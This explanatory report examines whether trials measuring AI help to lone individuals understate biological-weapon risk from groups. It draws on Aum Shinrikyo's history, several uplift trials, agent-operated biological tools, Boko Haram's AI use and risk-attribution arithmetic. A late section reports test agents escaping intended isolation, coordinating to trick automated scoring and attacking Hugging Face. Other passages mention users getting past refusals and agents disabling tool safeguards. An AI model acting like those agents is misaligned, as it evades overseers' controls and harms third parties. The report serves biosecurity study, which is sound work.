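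Limited police attention set back Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes. In autumn 1990, officers arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that it was building chemical weapons facilities on the site. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992. Danzig and colleagues call the police investigation plainly lax but find that even occasional or expected inquiries seriously hindered the work. A group can therefore lose much time before anyone outside it learns what it is doing.

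### Applying the history to groups that use AI

There are very few past cases to generalise from. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier. Bleek counts Aum and the 2001 letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their type. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) adds evidence by comparing how five militant groups learned, including Aum, the Provisional Irish Republican Army and Hezbollah. The comparison helps with general questions about organisation, but experience with guns and bombs may transfer poorly to biology.

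The surviving records are selective. Danzig's team could interview prisoners for at most an hour at a time and could not record them, and the head of the biological programme did not speak to the team. The Japanese police had concentrated on collecting evidence for the sarin trials. Japan executed Asahara and twelve other members in 2018, including Nakagawa and the head of the biological programme, so many gaps will probably remain. Historians also know most about programmes that attracted attention. A group that quietly gave up or hid successful work may have left no record.

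None of these programmes had modern AI. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reported that biosecurity specialists still cite Aum as the sort of group for which AI might lower the barriers. It also described University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, had used AI tools from at least five companies, including for combat operations and weapons engineering. This is evidence that an armed group will use several companies' models if they are available, but it does not show how much the models helped, and it does not concern biology.

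Any claim about what AI would have changed is an inference from past obstacles, and only experiments with teams can test parts of it. AI would most plausibly have eased the trade-off between secrecy and skill. Aum kept its work among a few trusted people and so lost access to expertise. A language model could answer some of the questions that such a group dares not ask an outsider, without the group having to recruit anyone. It could also explain a chemist's work to a physician, or turn scattered notes into a record that the next person can follow. If a model replaced a member, one fewer person might defect. Tests that measure only how much better a team performs would miss this benefit.

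The group could still be detected, because questions sent to a model on a company's servers leave records that the company can examine. The group would therefore replace the risk of an informer with the risk of monitoring. An open-weight model running on the group's own computers avoids that monitoring, if it is capable enough for the work.

It is less clear whether AI would correct bad management. A model could in principle give a leader a more honest assessment than frightened subordinates would. But the leader would have to ask for it, accept an unwelcome answer and describe the work accurately, and Asahara's subordinates were the ones who knew what was happening. Transformer also reports that models sometimes mislead novices with flattery and poor strategic advice. Group members who exaggerate their progress to please a leader could also use AI to make their false reports more convincing.

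Other barriers would mostly remain. A chatbot does not provide laboratory practice, premises, equipment or materials. It also does not give members a reason to trust one another or stop a neighbour from calling the police. Insiders face fewer of these barriers. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices, and they have good reason to be if the FBI was right about the 2001 case.

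## Trials of AI assistance for individuals and for teams

Experiments can measure what modern AI adds to people doing work comparable to that of past weapons programmes, which the history of those programmes cannot show. An experiment to settle whether tests of individuals understate the risk from groups would need four arms, with individuals and teams each tested with and without AI. Each of the main biology trials described here covers half of that design. RAND tested teams, and four other research groups tested people working alone.

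### RAND's planning teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play malicious groups and write plans for a biological attack. The twelve main teams had three members each. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models well. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two others had the internet and a different language model each. Over seven weeks, each member could spend up to 80 hours, or 240 per team.

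Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the biological and operational feasibility of each plan from 1 to 9. They gave provisional scores, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and then scored again. RAND multiplied the two feasibility scores and took the square root, so a plan with one high score and one very low score rated poorly overall.

Plans from teams with AI averaged 3.30 and plans from internet-only teams averaged 3.52, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). Teams with one of the models scored slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored somewhat worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan scored in the scale's satisfactory range.

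With so few teams, the exercise could detect only a difference of about one point. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they would have needed ten times as many teams to confirm a difference of 0.22. The comparison group had only four internet-only teams, so one unusual team could noticeably shift its average. One of these teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it scored lowest of the four.

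Three extra teams, all with access to AI, worked on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen. The third knew language models very well but lacked biological and operational experience, and it got the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to affect the results more than access to AI did.

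There is reason for some caution about the winning score. That team started and finished late, only four specialists scored its plan, and the plan skipped the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A typical reduction would have put its score below the best main team's 5.11. The researchers also attribute the plan's biology score to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model. The result therefore shows that people's research ability matters, but it is poor evidence that skill with AI can replace knowledge of biology.

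This exercise used models from summer 2023, and one of them refused many detailed questions, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### OpenAI's study of individuals

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people who worked alone. Fifty had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. OpenAI asked them to complete five written research tasks in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Each task covered one broad stage of the risk chain, and all but two participants finished in time.

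GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The experts used a special version that answered hazardous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent time trying to get around its refusals. The larger gain among experts may be partly due to the version they used.

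OpenAI saw a mild gain and RAND saw none, and OpenAI named its use of individuals instead of teams as one possible reason. But the studies also differed in length, scoring, tasks and model version, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of teamwork. OpenAI had chosen individuals because some past attackers had acted alone and such people can be hard to identify. It listed this choice among the study's limitations and said it planned to investigate group work. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

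### Computer-based work with several models

Newer models produced much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. (A different Zhang wrote the survey of safety policies.) Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically completed one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with AI could consult models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compare their answers.

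Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate overall as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. In their adjusted estimate, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times as accurate. That is still a large effect, and the whole interval is well above 1, the odds ratio that would mean no effect.

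On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices.

AI gave no measurable advantage on one long virology task. The researchers suspect this is because they had given every participant the central scientific paper, so participants didn't need to search the literature, where AI could have helped. If they are right, a team with a member who already knows the right paper may gain less from AI than a lone novice.

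The models often did better without the novices. On one set of molecular biology questions, models working alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Many participants seem to have been unable to recognise good answers when they had them. A more knowledgeable teammate might have helped, but everyone worked alone. The study also had no single-model arm, so it cannot show how much the choice of models contributed.

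### Laboratory work

Gains have been much harder to demonstrate in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, none of whom had laboratory experience. They attempted a routine procedure that took about three days. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

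Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the AI group about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the other had finished. A final laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three people in the AI group and two in the other.

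Romero-Severson and colleagues isolated the participants to prevent them from copying each other, because they were considering the threat from a person working mostly alone. They say that the effect of AI in groups also matters, and that whether to isolate participants should depend on the threat an evaluator wants to study.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, with 153 novices. In summer 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together stand in for a longer virology workflow. One arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and could switch between them freely, while the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their main measure in advance,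 and the assessors did not know who had used AI. The researchers also blocked email and messaging to keep participants from getting outside help.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a modest one.

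In an analysis they added later, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value under their statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter, but they estimated an 85.5% probability that it had some benefit.

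Partial results favoured AI more clearly. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other arm, and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Partial success is more useful to a team than to a lone actor. On the main measure, the share of people who complete every task, someone who completes one task and fails the next counts as a failure. This is appropriate for a person working alone, but in a group another member might be able to do the next task. A trial that reports only this measure could therefore miss much of what AI would contribute to a group.

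The table lists the five studies side by side. Their results cannot be ranked, because Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

| Study | Unit tested | AI access | Task | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams of three | One model from 2023 | Written attack plans | 12 main teams | 3.30 with AI, 3.52 without, on a 9-point scale; not significant |
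| OpenAI | Individuals | GPT-4 | Written research tasks | 50 experts, 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a 10-point scale; not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | Individuals | Several models | Computer-based problems | 57 novices | Accuracy over 17% with AI, about 5% without; significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Individuals | ChatGPT o1 | Three-day laboratory procedure | 10 novices | 3 of 5 with AI and 1 of 5 without finished on the first attempt; too small to test |
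| Hong and colleagues | Individuals | Several models | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 153 novices | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core tasks; not significant |

### Why individual results cannot simply be scaled up

A team's result depends on whether its members' skills overlap. Suppose a project has two stages and two people, each good at a different stage. Each person has an 80% chance of completing the stage they are good at and a 10% chance of completing the other. Either person working alone has an 8% chance of finishing the project. If each takes the stage they are good at, the pair has a 64% chance. Now suppose AI raises each 10% chance to 50%. A person working alone then has a 40% chance, but the pair's chance stays at 64%, because AI has improved only skills the pair did not need.

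The outcome changes if we add a stage at which both people have only a 10% chance of success. AI then raises one person's chance of finishing from 0.8% to 20%, and the pair's from 6.4% to 32%. The pair gains about 26 percentage points and the individual about 19. These figures are invented and assume that the stages are independent, but they show that the uplift measured in individuals can be larger or smaller than a team's. In both cases the pair with AI is still more likely to succeed than the individual with AI.

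Teammates may also fail for the same reasons. If three novices separately attempted the core tasks in the Hong trial, each with the AI arm's 5.2% success rate, the chance that at least one would finish would be about 15% if their failures were independent. If their failures all came from the same wrong advice from the same model, the chance would stay close to 5%. Adding people with similar training who ask similar questions may therefore help much less than their number suggests.

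Teammates can catch a model's mistakes. In the Hong trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the more difficult tasks. Novices with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. An experienced teammate might have noticed the errors before anyone acted on them. Checking takes time, though, and one RAND team thought verifying its model's answers might cancel out the benefit.

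A mistake in one member's field can also spoil the rest of the team's work if nobody catches it. One RAND team with AI scored 4.50 for operational feasibility but only 1.25 for biology, which reduced its overall score to 2.37. The specialists judged its biological details confusing or wrong, and the team had based its operational planning on those details. It is unclear whether the mistakes came from the model or the team members.

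Confidence makes such errors harder to stop. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time. Equally certain novices without AI were right about 35% of the time, so those with AI were still better calibrated. If teammates accept a confident answer without checking it, they also accept any mistake in it.

### The argument that AI replaces teammates

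A sceptic can accept all this and still defend testing individuals. People could form groups long before language models existed, so groups are not a new risk. With AI, however, one person may no longer need accomplices. If the model does the work of the missing planner, analyst or adviser, then a trial of one person with AI is in effect a trial of a small team, and it tests the new risk. The history of secret programmes strengthens this argument, because every recruit might reveal the plan and a model reduces the need to recruit. The two-stage example above also fits the argument, since AI helped the individual a great deal but did not help the pair.

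The best evidence for this view comes from business. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on real product innovation problems alone or with one colleague, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. The journal version lists 791 participants and reports the same result. Warwick Business School's *AI-Team*, an article based on the study, concludes that AI can fill roles people normally associate with human colleagues.

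This result supports the claim that AI can provide some of the benefits of a teammate, but it does not by itself show that a teammate adds nothing once everyone has AI. Suppose that individuals score 50 without AI and 60 with it, and that pairs without AI also score 60. If pairs with AI score 60 too, the second person adds nothing once AI is available, and testing only individuals is enough. If pairs with AI score 75, AI has helped pairs more than individuals. Individuals with AI match pairs without it in both cases, so that match does not show which case is true. None of the five biology studies compares individuals with AI to teams with AI, so they cannot settle the question for biology either.

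### From product ideas to laboratory work

The business result probably carries over best to planning and computer-based work. A product proposal and a research plan are both documents, and a language model can contribute directly to either. The finding that novices outscored experts on biology questions also supports the idea that a model can stand in for a specialist who answers questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines, a job that a colleague would otherwise do.

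The professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on problems from their own industry and were well placed to notice a bad suggestion, an advantage many attackers would lack. Hong and colleagues think that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. RAND's two least knowledgeable teams had AI and still produced some of the worst plans. A model may therefore be a better substitute for a teammate when the user already has some of the necessary expertise.

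Laboratory work also involves skills that people learn by watching. Participants in both arms of the Hong trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. While preparing their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. A colleague at the same bench would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Switching to the text-based o1 model seemed to solve the problem.

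The Los Alamos pilot offers weak evidence of what such a colleague might add. Participants who got stuck received brief guidance from a specialist before they tried again. The AI group's lead then fell from two people to one, which is consistent with human advice partly making up for the lack of a model. But the second attempt also gave people more practice, and with five people in each group, the change could easily be due to chance.

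Colleagues provide labour as well as advice. Three people can run more procedures and spend more hours in a laboratory than one person with a chatbot can. Laboratory automation could replace some of this labour, but no participant in these trials had a model that operated laboratory equipment for them.

Secrecy supports the replacement argument. Employees of the same company can talk openly and ask others for help. In a hidden group, a second person may be less useful because of the distrust and compartmentalisation that hampered past weapons programmes.

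These comparisons may also change as models improve. Hong's participants used the models of summer 2025, and 40% of those with AI never gave a model an image to analyse. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case, partly because users will become more skilled and developers are building tools around the models. A system that could watch a novice's technique and correct it reliably would replace much more of what an experienced colleague provides than a text conversation does.

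## Several AI models, tools and agents used together

In these trials, people used AI mainly by asking a model questions. A person or group could also have a model operate specialised software, or set several AI agents to work on one project. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it plan, use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Developers mostly test models and tools separately, so the value of those tests depends on whether their findings still hold when the parts are used together.

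### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of "safe components, unsafe assembly". A model may refuse harmful requests in an ordinary chat but still enable harm when the software around it links many tool calls over a long task. Conversely, strong controls can keep the overall risk low even if the model has worrying abilities. Testing the model alone could therefore understate or overstate the risk.

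Brundage and colleagues treat this as one of four "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about a whole organisation from one part of it. Two of the others also matter for biological evaluations. An auditor who examines only the public version of a model may miss a riskier one that the company uses internally or supplies to a partner. A company may also add a tool or loosen a filter after the test, so that the result describes a system users no longer have. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop holding.

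Their main remedy is to audit each company as a whole. This would help catch dangerous combinations of one company's own systems, but an audit of either company could easily miss a user combining products from two companies with free software from a university. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in non-biological tests that models individually judged safe could together complete harmful tasks that none completed alone.

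Older industries have dealt with similar problems for decades. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews audits of system integration, which examine how parts work together. The aerospace industry has used these audits since the 1960s and expects evidence at the level where a fault occurs, so a fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. Integration can still fail, as it did when two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Analysts attributed the crashes partly to control software that went into service without adequate review and to pilots' lack of training in countering its errors.

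In a review of AI audits, Davis and colleagues started with 4,259 documents and found 58 that treat integration as central to an audit. Nearly two-thirds of these propose an approach rather than apply an existing one. The review distinguishes integration among the components of one AI system, between a system and the setting where people use it, and between two or more AI systems. Methods for dealing with faults between AI systems were the hardest to find. Audits that covered general-purpose models usually separated the model's risks from those of the product built on it, and the companies responsible for each rarely worked together to trace risks through the whole chain.

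The review's searches ended in November 2024, so it misses more recent work, and none of the application areas it lists involves biological misuse. Misuse is also harder to audit than the cases the review covers. An auditor can ask a hospital to show the AI systems it has connected, but threat actors don't disclose the systems they combine, so evaluators have to guess the combination and build it themselves.

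Evaluators also cannot fully follow the aerospace rule, because they cannot run the whole risk chain. They can test a combination of models, tools and agents only on the computer-based stages and on harmless substitutes for the other stages.

### Language models that operate biological tools

The combination that has received the most attention in biology is a language model operating a biological tool. Developers have released more than 1,100 of these tools since 2019, according to a 2025 index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Most of the tools need a trained operator, which has limited who can misuse them. That limit would weaken if a language model could take the operator's place.

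Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested the early steps of this process for RAND. They ran seven leading models, some open-weight and some closed, as agents. In one part of the study, the agents had to name a suitable tool for a task, either from a list or in their own words. In the other, they had to use two tools on simple tasks. The researchers had already downloaded both tools and installed the supporting software.

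The agents were good at choosing tools when a question described a function, and many models scored at or near 80%. Every model did worse when the question described a research scenario and the agent had to work out which function it needed. Many of these scores fell to between 30% and 70%.

Safeguards caused part of that drop. The closed-weight models often refused the scenario questions, or an external filter blocked the questions, and the researchers counted both as denials. For those models, a low score may reflect safeguards as well as lack of ability. But models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse on the scenarios, so denials do not explain the whole drop.

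When operating the tools, agents generally navigated the files and followed a sensible order of steps, but most could not complete the tasks every time. A single data-handling mistake often spoiled an otherwise reasonable attempt. Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail they gave the agents, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks but not reliably, and on one task many models appeared to do worse with it. The researchers suspect that the extra detail did not address the mistakes the agents were making.

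An expert accomplice may add little by only writing a better opening instruction, but might add much more by watching the agent and correcting it, because so many attempts failed through one mistake. Lee and colleagues think that even minor corrections could substantially improve reliability, but they gave each agent a single instruction and then left it alone.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter over a longer project. Suppose an agent must use five tools in sequence and operates each correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It completes the sequence about 33% of the time. If a person catches and fixes half of the errors, each step succeeds 90% of the time and the whole sequence about 59% of the time. Adding parts to a system does not automatically make it more dangerous, because each extra step is another chance to fail, and an agent that seems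 competent with one tool may be unreliable when it has to use five.

Lee and colleagues think their results probably underestimate the risk, because they tested without human guidance and did not try to get past refusals. They do not know whether two other limitations led them to overestimate or underestimate it. They tested each tool separately, although real projects often use several in sequence, and some models may have recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently. The study had no human comparison group, so it does not measure uplift, and nobody checked in a laboratory whether the tools' outputs would work. The study supports the claim that agents can begin to use these tools, but falls far short of showing that a novice could use them to cause harm.

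A month later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop leading AI models, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which draws on experts from its member companies and from biosecurity organisations. The brief warns that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities that are "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation". It reports no experiment of its own and cites the RAND study as its evidence that agents can choose and operate tools, so it does not independently confirm RAND's findings.

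The brief distinguishes two kinds of risk. Agents may lower barriers, so that more people can use existing capabilities, and they may raise the ceiling of harm, so that skilled people can do things that were previously impractical. RAND's results mainly concern lower barriers, because the study tested basic operation. The case for a higher ceiling is based on expert judgement about what agents could do later. A coordinated group with a trained biologist would gain less than a novice from lower barriers but would be much better placed to exploit a higher ceiling.

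A Frontier Model Forum brief calls for evaluations of models and tools in combination, including tasks with many steps. Testing every combination is not feasible, since seven models and 1,100 tools already make 7,700 pairs. However, the brief notes that many tools are defensive or purely analytical and that risk varies greatly between them, so evaluators could start with a short list. It also reports experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough on their own, because agents may ignore or disable them. The brief concludes that no single organisation can manage these risks, which is probably right, but it does not settle which company should test which combination or who should act on a bad result.

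### Why every developer can report a small risk

The choice of baseline for marginal risk matters even more when people can combine systems. Suppose a threat actor could use two language models, A and B, from different companies, and a biological tool, C. The table gives hypothetical probabilities that a project succeeds with each set of systems. With none of them, the probability is zero.

| Systems available | Chance of success |
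|---|---|
| A | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 0.06 |
| A and C | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.30 |
| A, B and C | 0.32 |

Models A and B are close substitutes, so having both is barely better than having one. C is useless without a model to operate it, but it makes either model six times as useful.

A's developer could test its model alone and report a risk of 0.05. It could instead count B and C as already available and report that A adds only 0.02, raising the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.32. B's developer can make the same calculation and also report 0.02. Both figures are correct, but A and B together raise the chance from 0 to 0.32. C's developer can test its tool alone and truthfully report 0. The reports of 0.02, 0.02 and 0 add up to 0.04, an eighth of the actual figure.

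Taken together, the reports are misleading because they use different baselines. If C's developer used the same baseline as the other two developers, it would report that C adds 0.26.

One way to avoid this is to test each new system together with everything released before it. The increases then add up to 0.32, and at least one developer has to report a large one. But the order of release determines which developer that is. If the order is A, B, C, the increases are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.26. If the order is C, A, B, they are 0, 0.30 and 0.02. Model A's reported increase is six times as large in the second case, although the model itself is the same.

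The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging what each system adds over every order in which the systems can be combined. Three systems can be added in six orders. A adds 0.05 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.01 when it follows only B, 0.30 when it follows only C, and 0.02 in the two orders where it comes last. These six contributions total 0.45, so A's average is 0.075. B has the same average by symmetry. C adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 0.25 in the two where it follows one model, and 0.26 in the two where it follows both, so its average is 0.17.

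| System | Risk when tested alone | Risk added to the other two | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.075 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.075 |
| C | 0 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Sum | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Only the Shapley shares add up to the risk of the full combination. They describe each system's contribution reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to which systems a regulator should restrict. Withdrawing A would reduce the chance of success by 0.02, less than its share of 0.075, because B would still be available. Withdrawing C would reduce it by 0.26, which is more than C's share.

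The method also needs a result for every possible combination of systems, which means seven tests for three systems and 1,023 for ten. Evaluators cannot directly measure the chance of a successful attack, so they would have to use scores on safer tasks, which may not rise in proportion to the real risk. The biology studies described so far, including the novice trial with several companies' models, do not provide the numbers the method needs.

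Even so, the example suggests an easier check, which is to test A together with C and leave B out of the baseline. A developer that did this would find a chance of 0.30 and learn that its model can supply nearly everything the tool needs. It would miss this if it only compared A with a world that already has B and C.

### What open-weight models change

When someone releases a tool that makes a model more dangerous, a company that hosts the model itself can restrict it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict copies that people have already downloaded. The developer's risk assessment covers the tools that exist at release, but people can also use the model with tools released later. In the example, A and B together give a chance of 0.06, which rises to 0.32 when C appears. If A and B are both open-weight models, neither developer can restrict the downloaded copies in response.

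Open-weight models also limit what other companies' safeguards can achieve. If B is freely available, restricting A lowers the chance of success only from 0.32 to 0.30. Reflection AI used similar reasoning when it compared Beam with other open-weight models, but this reasoning works for each model only because others exist.

Refusals were also uneven in the RAND study, coming mostly from the closed-weight models. Frontier Model Forum adds that people could modify open-weight models or combine them with outside tools in ways that defeat existing safeguards. An evaluator who tests a combination with every safeguard working may therefore be testing a safer system than a determined group would use.

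Open-weight models make combinations easier to study. Outside researchers can test these models with any tool without asking a company for access, and can repeat the test whenever an important new tool appears. The model also does not change between tests, which removes part of the problem Brundage and colleagues describe, in which a company alters a system after an audit.

### An armed group that used six companies' models

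This matters more because real groups use more than one AI product. The best evidence is the University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram that Antonia Juelich published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she interviewed 27 former members face to face in north-east Nigeria, in 57 interviews. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, which come from six companies.

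Both main factions used AI for more than propaganda. Former members said it helped with weapons, tactical planning, security and reviews of past missions. In an interview with the news agency AFP, which appears in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said that the groups had "dedicated units" for AI and organised training in how to use it, and that this was more than a few commanders trying out chatbots. ADF Magazine quotes her finding that users had got around some of the models' safeguards.

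A group that trains its members can teach them what one person has learned about a model, while a lone actor has to discover it all himself or herself. Most of the trials of AI assistance prevented this sharing by having people work separately. The organisation of the Nigerian factions therefore suggests that results for first-time users working alone may not apply to members of an established group.

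DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, saw extremists swap prompts and links to AI conversations and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Several people may therefore share an account, and a group may also use accounts with several companies. A company that treats each account as one person would misjudge both cases, and no company sees what a group does on its competitors' systems.

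The Cambridge study relies on what former members remember and choose to tell, which limits its value as evidence about combined systems. One former member said that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). This explains why fighters valued the tools, but does not show whether the answers were right. The published accounts also do not establish that fighters combined models on a single task. Members may have used whichever model was on their phone.

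The study also does not concern biology. Boko Haram already had fighters, weapons and experience in using them, and AI was helping with work that the group knew how to do. A biological project would require skills that the group has not shown. The laboratory trials with novices are more relevant to whether AI would help such a group with unfamiliar laboratory work.

### AI agents that cooperate

AI agents can also work together, sometimes without anyone intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Many found a way to communicate, and a large number then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records with OpenAI's permission and reported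 their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the figure of 700. No human attacker directed the agents. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the automated scoring. The investigators concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked.

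The agents divided the work much as a group of people might. One agent acted as coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator, sometimes through other agents. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but that produced information for the others. According to METR, the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

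The incident involved more than one model, all from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and attributes most of the rest to an unreleased internal model. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well models from competing companies would cooperate.

The investigation was short, with six days on OpenAI's premises. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the communication. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR states that the text indicates any other removal important to the conclusions. These limits do not cast serious doubt on the central finding that hundreds of agents worked together.

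The AI agents in this incident coordinated while working on software, and the report does not assess whether they could help anyone make a biological weapon.

Communication between agents matters for how evaluators interpret tests of single agents. The calculation for many unconnected users also works for agents that attempt a task independently, but it fails once agents share what they learn, because one agent's discovery improves the chances of all the others. Evaluators also have to verify that agents are isolated, since agents that OpenAI had intended to be isolated were not.

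In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists among the lessons for security that threat actors may adopt collectives of agents. Like a single model replacing a recruit, such a collective would reduce the risk of informers but leave records on any company servers it used.

Cooperating agents might speed up literature searches, design and planning in biology but make little difference to the laboratory stages, unless people or automated equipment could carry out the experiments for them. Agents that attack software can see at once whether an idea worked, so a shared discovery spreads quickly, whereas many biological questions can't be answered without an experiment. Jasper Götting of SecureBio made a related point to The Irish Times, saying that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect but that detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow" laboratory work.

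## Estimating the risk from groups as well as individuals

A trial may show that AI helps people complete more tasks, but it does not give the probability of an attack. To estimate that, analysts multiply four quantities:

number of actors × chance that an actor makes an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × harm from a success

Suppose there are one million possible attackers, one in a million of them tries each year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 100,000 people. Expected deaths are then 1,000 a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, expected deaths double to 2,000. If twice as many people also try because the odds are better, expected deaths rise to 4,000. An uplift trial helps estimate only the chance of success, and often only part of it.

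Most of the other numbers come from expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the links between a model's abilities and the resulting risk are too complex for a direct formula. It asks experts to estimate each quantity for models at different levels of ability, and to say how sure they are.

### The GovAI model

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied this approach for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. He considered only epidemics that "lone wolves" cause deliberately and that kill more than 10,000 people. His definition of a lone wolf includes groups of up to five people if no state or terrorist organisation directs them. Bruce Ivins would count, but Aum Shinrikyo would not, because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

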